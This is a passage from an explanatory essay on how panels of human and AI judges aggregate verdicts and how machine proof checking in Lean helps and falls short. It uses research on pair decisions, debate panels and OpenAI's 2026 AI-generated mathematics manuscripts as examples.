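Selection and training can make the problem worse by making judges more alike. If five judges are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is also right only 80% of the time, whereas the majority verdict of five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. An organiser choosing between slightly more accurate judges and more varied ones may therefore do better with the varied ones, as long as each is right more often than not.

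### Pairs of unequal ability

People who decide together usually talk instead of just voting. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how well this works in pairs. Each pair saw two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast. Each person privately judged whether the first or second display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

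The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how steeply their choices shifted from one display to the other as the difference in contrast grew. Their best model assumes that people share only how confident they are. Confidence can be treated as a number, positive for the second display and negative for the first. Its average size is proportional to s, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1. If a pair adds their two numbers, the sum's average size is proportional to s₁ + s₂. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √2 rather than 2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

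The pair does better than its better member, whose sensitivity is s₁, only if

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁, which means s₂ > (√2 − 1)s₁ ≈ 0.41s₁.

The table sets the better member's sensitivity at 1. The last column shows what the pair could achieve if each person conveyed exactly what they saw and how reliable their eyesight was.

| Weaker member | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing full information |
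|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

A weak partner always helps a little when the pair shares full information, but can do harm when they share only their confidence, because the pair gives the weaker person's confidence as much weight as the stronger person's. On a display where the better member is right 84% of the time, a partner would start to do harm if they were right less than about 66% of the time.

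The results fitted this model. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly made one person's display harder to see on some trials, and the benefit disappeared. In most cases where the ratio was below 0.4, the pair did worse than its better member. Pairs still benefited from talking when nobody told them the right answers, which is encouraging for supervision. They did not beat the better member when they could see only each other's choices.

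In that second experiment, the handicap moved unpredictably between the two people, so they could hardly have known whom to trust. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a later version in which the same person always had the worse display. Pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member.

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) found a likely reason why pairs can do worse than their better member. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, they measured how much weight people in Denmark, Iran and China gave their partner's opinion. People weighted the two opinions nearly equally however much the partners differed in ability, even when the researchers told them about the difference or paid them for joint accuracy. If two people who are right 90% and 60% of the time settle every disagreement by tossing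 a coin, they will be right 75% of the time.

The way people express confidence matters too. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that the harm from a weaker partner disappeared when pairs expressed confidence through a non-verbal system that the experimenters supplied, but pairs of similar ability gained less from the system than from talking freely.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from discussion. Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* points out that taking the more confident person's answer gives the same improvement. *Does interaction matter?* found the same for people of similar reliability. When their reliability differed, discussion was more accurate than following the more confident person, which suggests that people notice a partner's unreliability to some extent. Neither method helps when people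 are most confident about wrong answers. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites experiments in which pairs kept relying on confidence in such cases and did worse than individuals.

The limit of 0.41 may not apply to arguments, and Bahrami and colleagues leave open how far it extends. People can't show a partner that a patch looked darker, whereas in the puzzle experiments one person with a good explanation usually convinced the group. Pairs of debate judges probably fall in between, since they can point to a line in the transcript but may not agree about what it proves.

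### Panels of judges after a debate

After their experiments on debates about unfamiliar technology, Carro and colleagues formed 72 panels, each of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These increases compare panels before the debate with panels after it, so they don't measure the benefit of voting. About 43 of the 216 panel members switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points even without a vote. Across the three experiments that supplied the panels, 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. The panels were right slightly more often, 62.5% of the time, but with only 72 panels the difference could easily be due to chance. Weighting votes by confidence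 raised the number of correct panels from 45 to 47, which is also too small an increase to show that weighting was better.

The figures fit the Condorcet theorem. About 48% of the individual judges were right before the debate, so the theorem implies that a majority vote of three judges would be right just under 48% of the time. After the debate, 59% were right, which implies about 63% for a panel of three. Voting is therefore worth adding once a debate has raised most judges' accuracy above 50%, but may lower accuracy otherwise.

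The members' beliefs made a much larger difference. After the debate, the majority was right in 30 of the 36 panels where most members had started with a true general belief, but in 15 of the 36 where most had started with a false one. An organiser who doesn't know which belief is true can't select members who hold it, but can at least avoid a panel whose members all start with the same view.

Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes, and the number of correct verdicts went from 80 to 79 out of 127. In another, each person exchanged messages with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and correct verdicts went from 57 to 60 out of 105. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both experiments. The discussions also took extra time and, in the first experiment, required a coordinator.

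Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. Researchers told each of several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief, then had the copies vote. The vote was right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference well within chance. Copies of one model probably share most of their errors, so four more copies add little. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% during the discussion.

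Discussion helped when the AI judges were diverse. In panels of seven that mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic description, it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, though this may be due to chance. The experiment varied the models and the descriptions together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. The mix of models seems the more likely cause, since the models were trained on different data and should have different gaps in their knowledge.

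### Checking proofs by machine

In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, and the program tests whether every step follows from the rules. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the check, and the program can't skip a step even if the conclusion seems obvious.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, on 372 mathematical problems by the count in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Few people could judge even one of these manuscripts, and there are far too many for those few to read quickly. About 42% of the main results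 came with a proof in Lean.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong plus or minus sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. We can't infer the overall error rate from these 17, because nobody could have examined all 722 manuscripts in that time. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as expecting most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to have possibly serious errors. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

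A proof checker catches errors like a wrong sign, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement says what its author claims. For example, Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. A reader who expects ordinary subtraction would call the statement false. Lean will also accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 ends in 7, because no such primes exist to serve as counterexamples. A real theorem could contain an impossible assumption that is much harder to notice.

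This reduces the number of judgements a person must make, but not the ability each one requires. In the earlier example, a judge who was right on each step 95% of the time would get all 40 steps right about 13% of the time. If a machine checks the steps and the same judge assesses only the theorem's statement and three definitions, the judge would get all four right about 81% of the time. A judge who is right on each 80% of the time would get all four right about 41% of the time. These four judgements may also be harder than checking an average step, since a person must know the subject to see that a definition is subtly wrong.

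The formal proof can also differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof presenting a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem and the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

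*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written and Lean proofs step by step. At one point, the written proof takes out the fourth power of a function, while the Lean proof takes out its square. The written proof also relies on an earlier published result that the Lean proof doesn't use. The Lean check therefore doesn't verify those steps in the paper, even if the theorem is true.

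People also have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish either. They may also struggle to understand the proof. According to Infobae, a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A checked proof that nobody understands can still show that a theorem is true, but mathematicians can't easily learn from it or notice if it answers the wrong question.

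When people can't examine a proof, they have to rely on whoever can. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang-Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Everyone else has only that committee's reputation and the reasons it gives to go on.

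Machine checking is also unavailable for most disputes that people judge. In the dispute about the two hospitals, a computer could confirm every death rate, but it could not determine which comparison should count.
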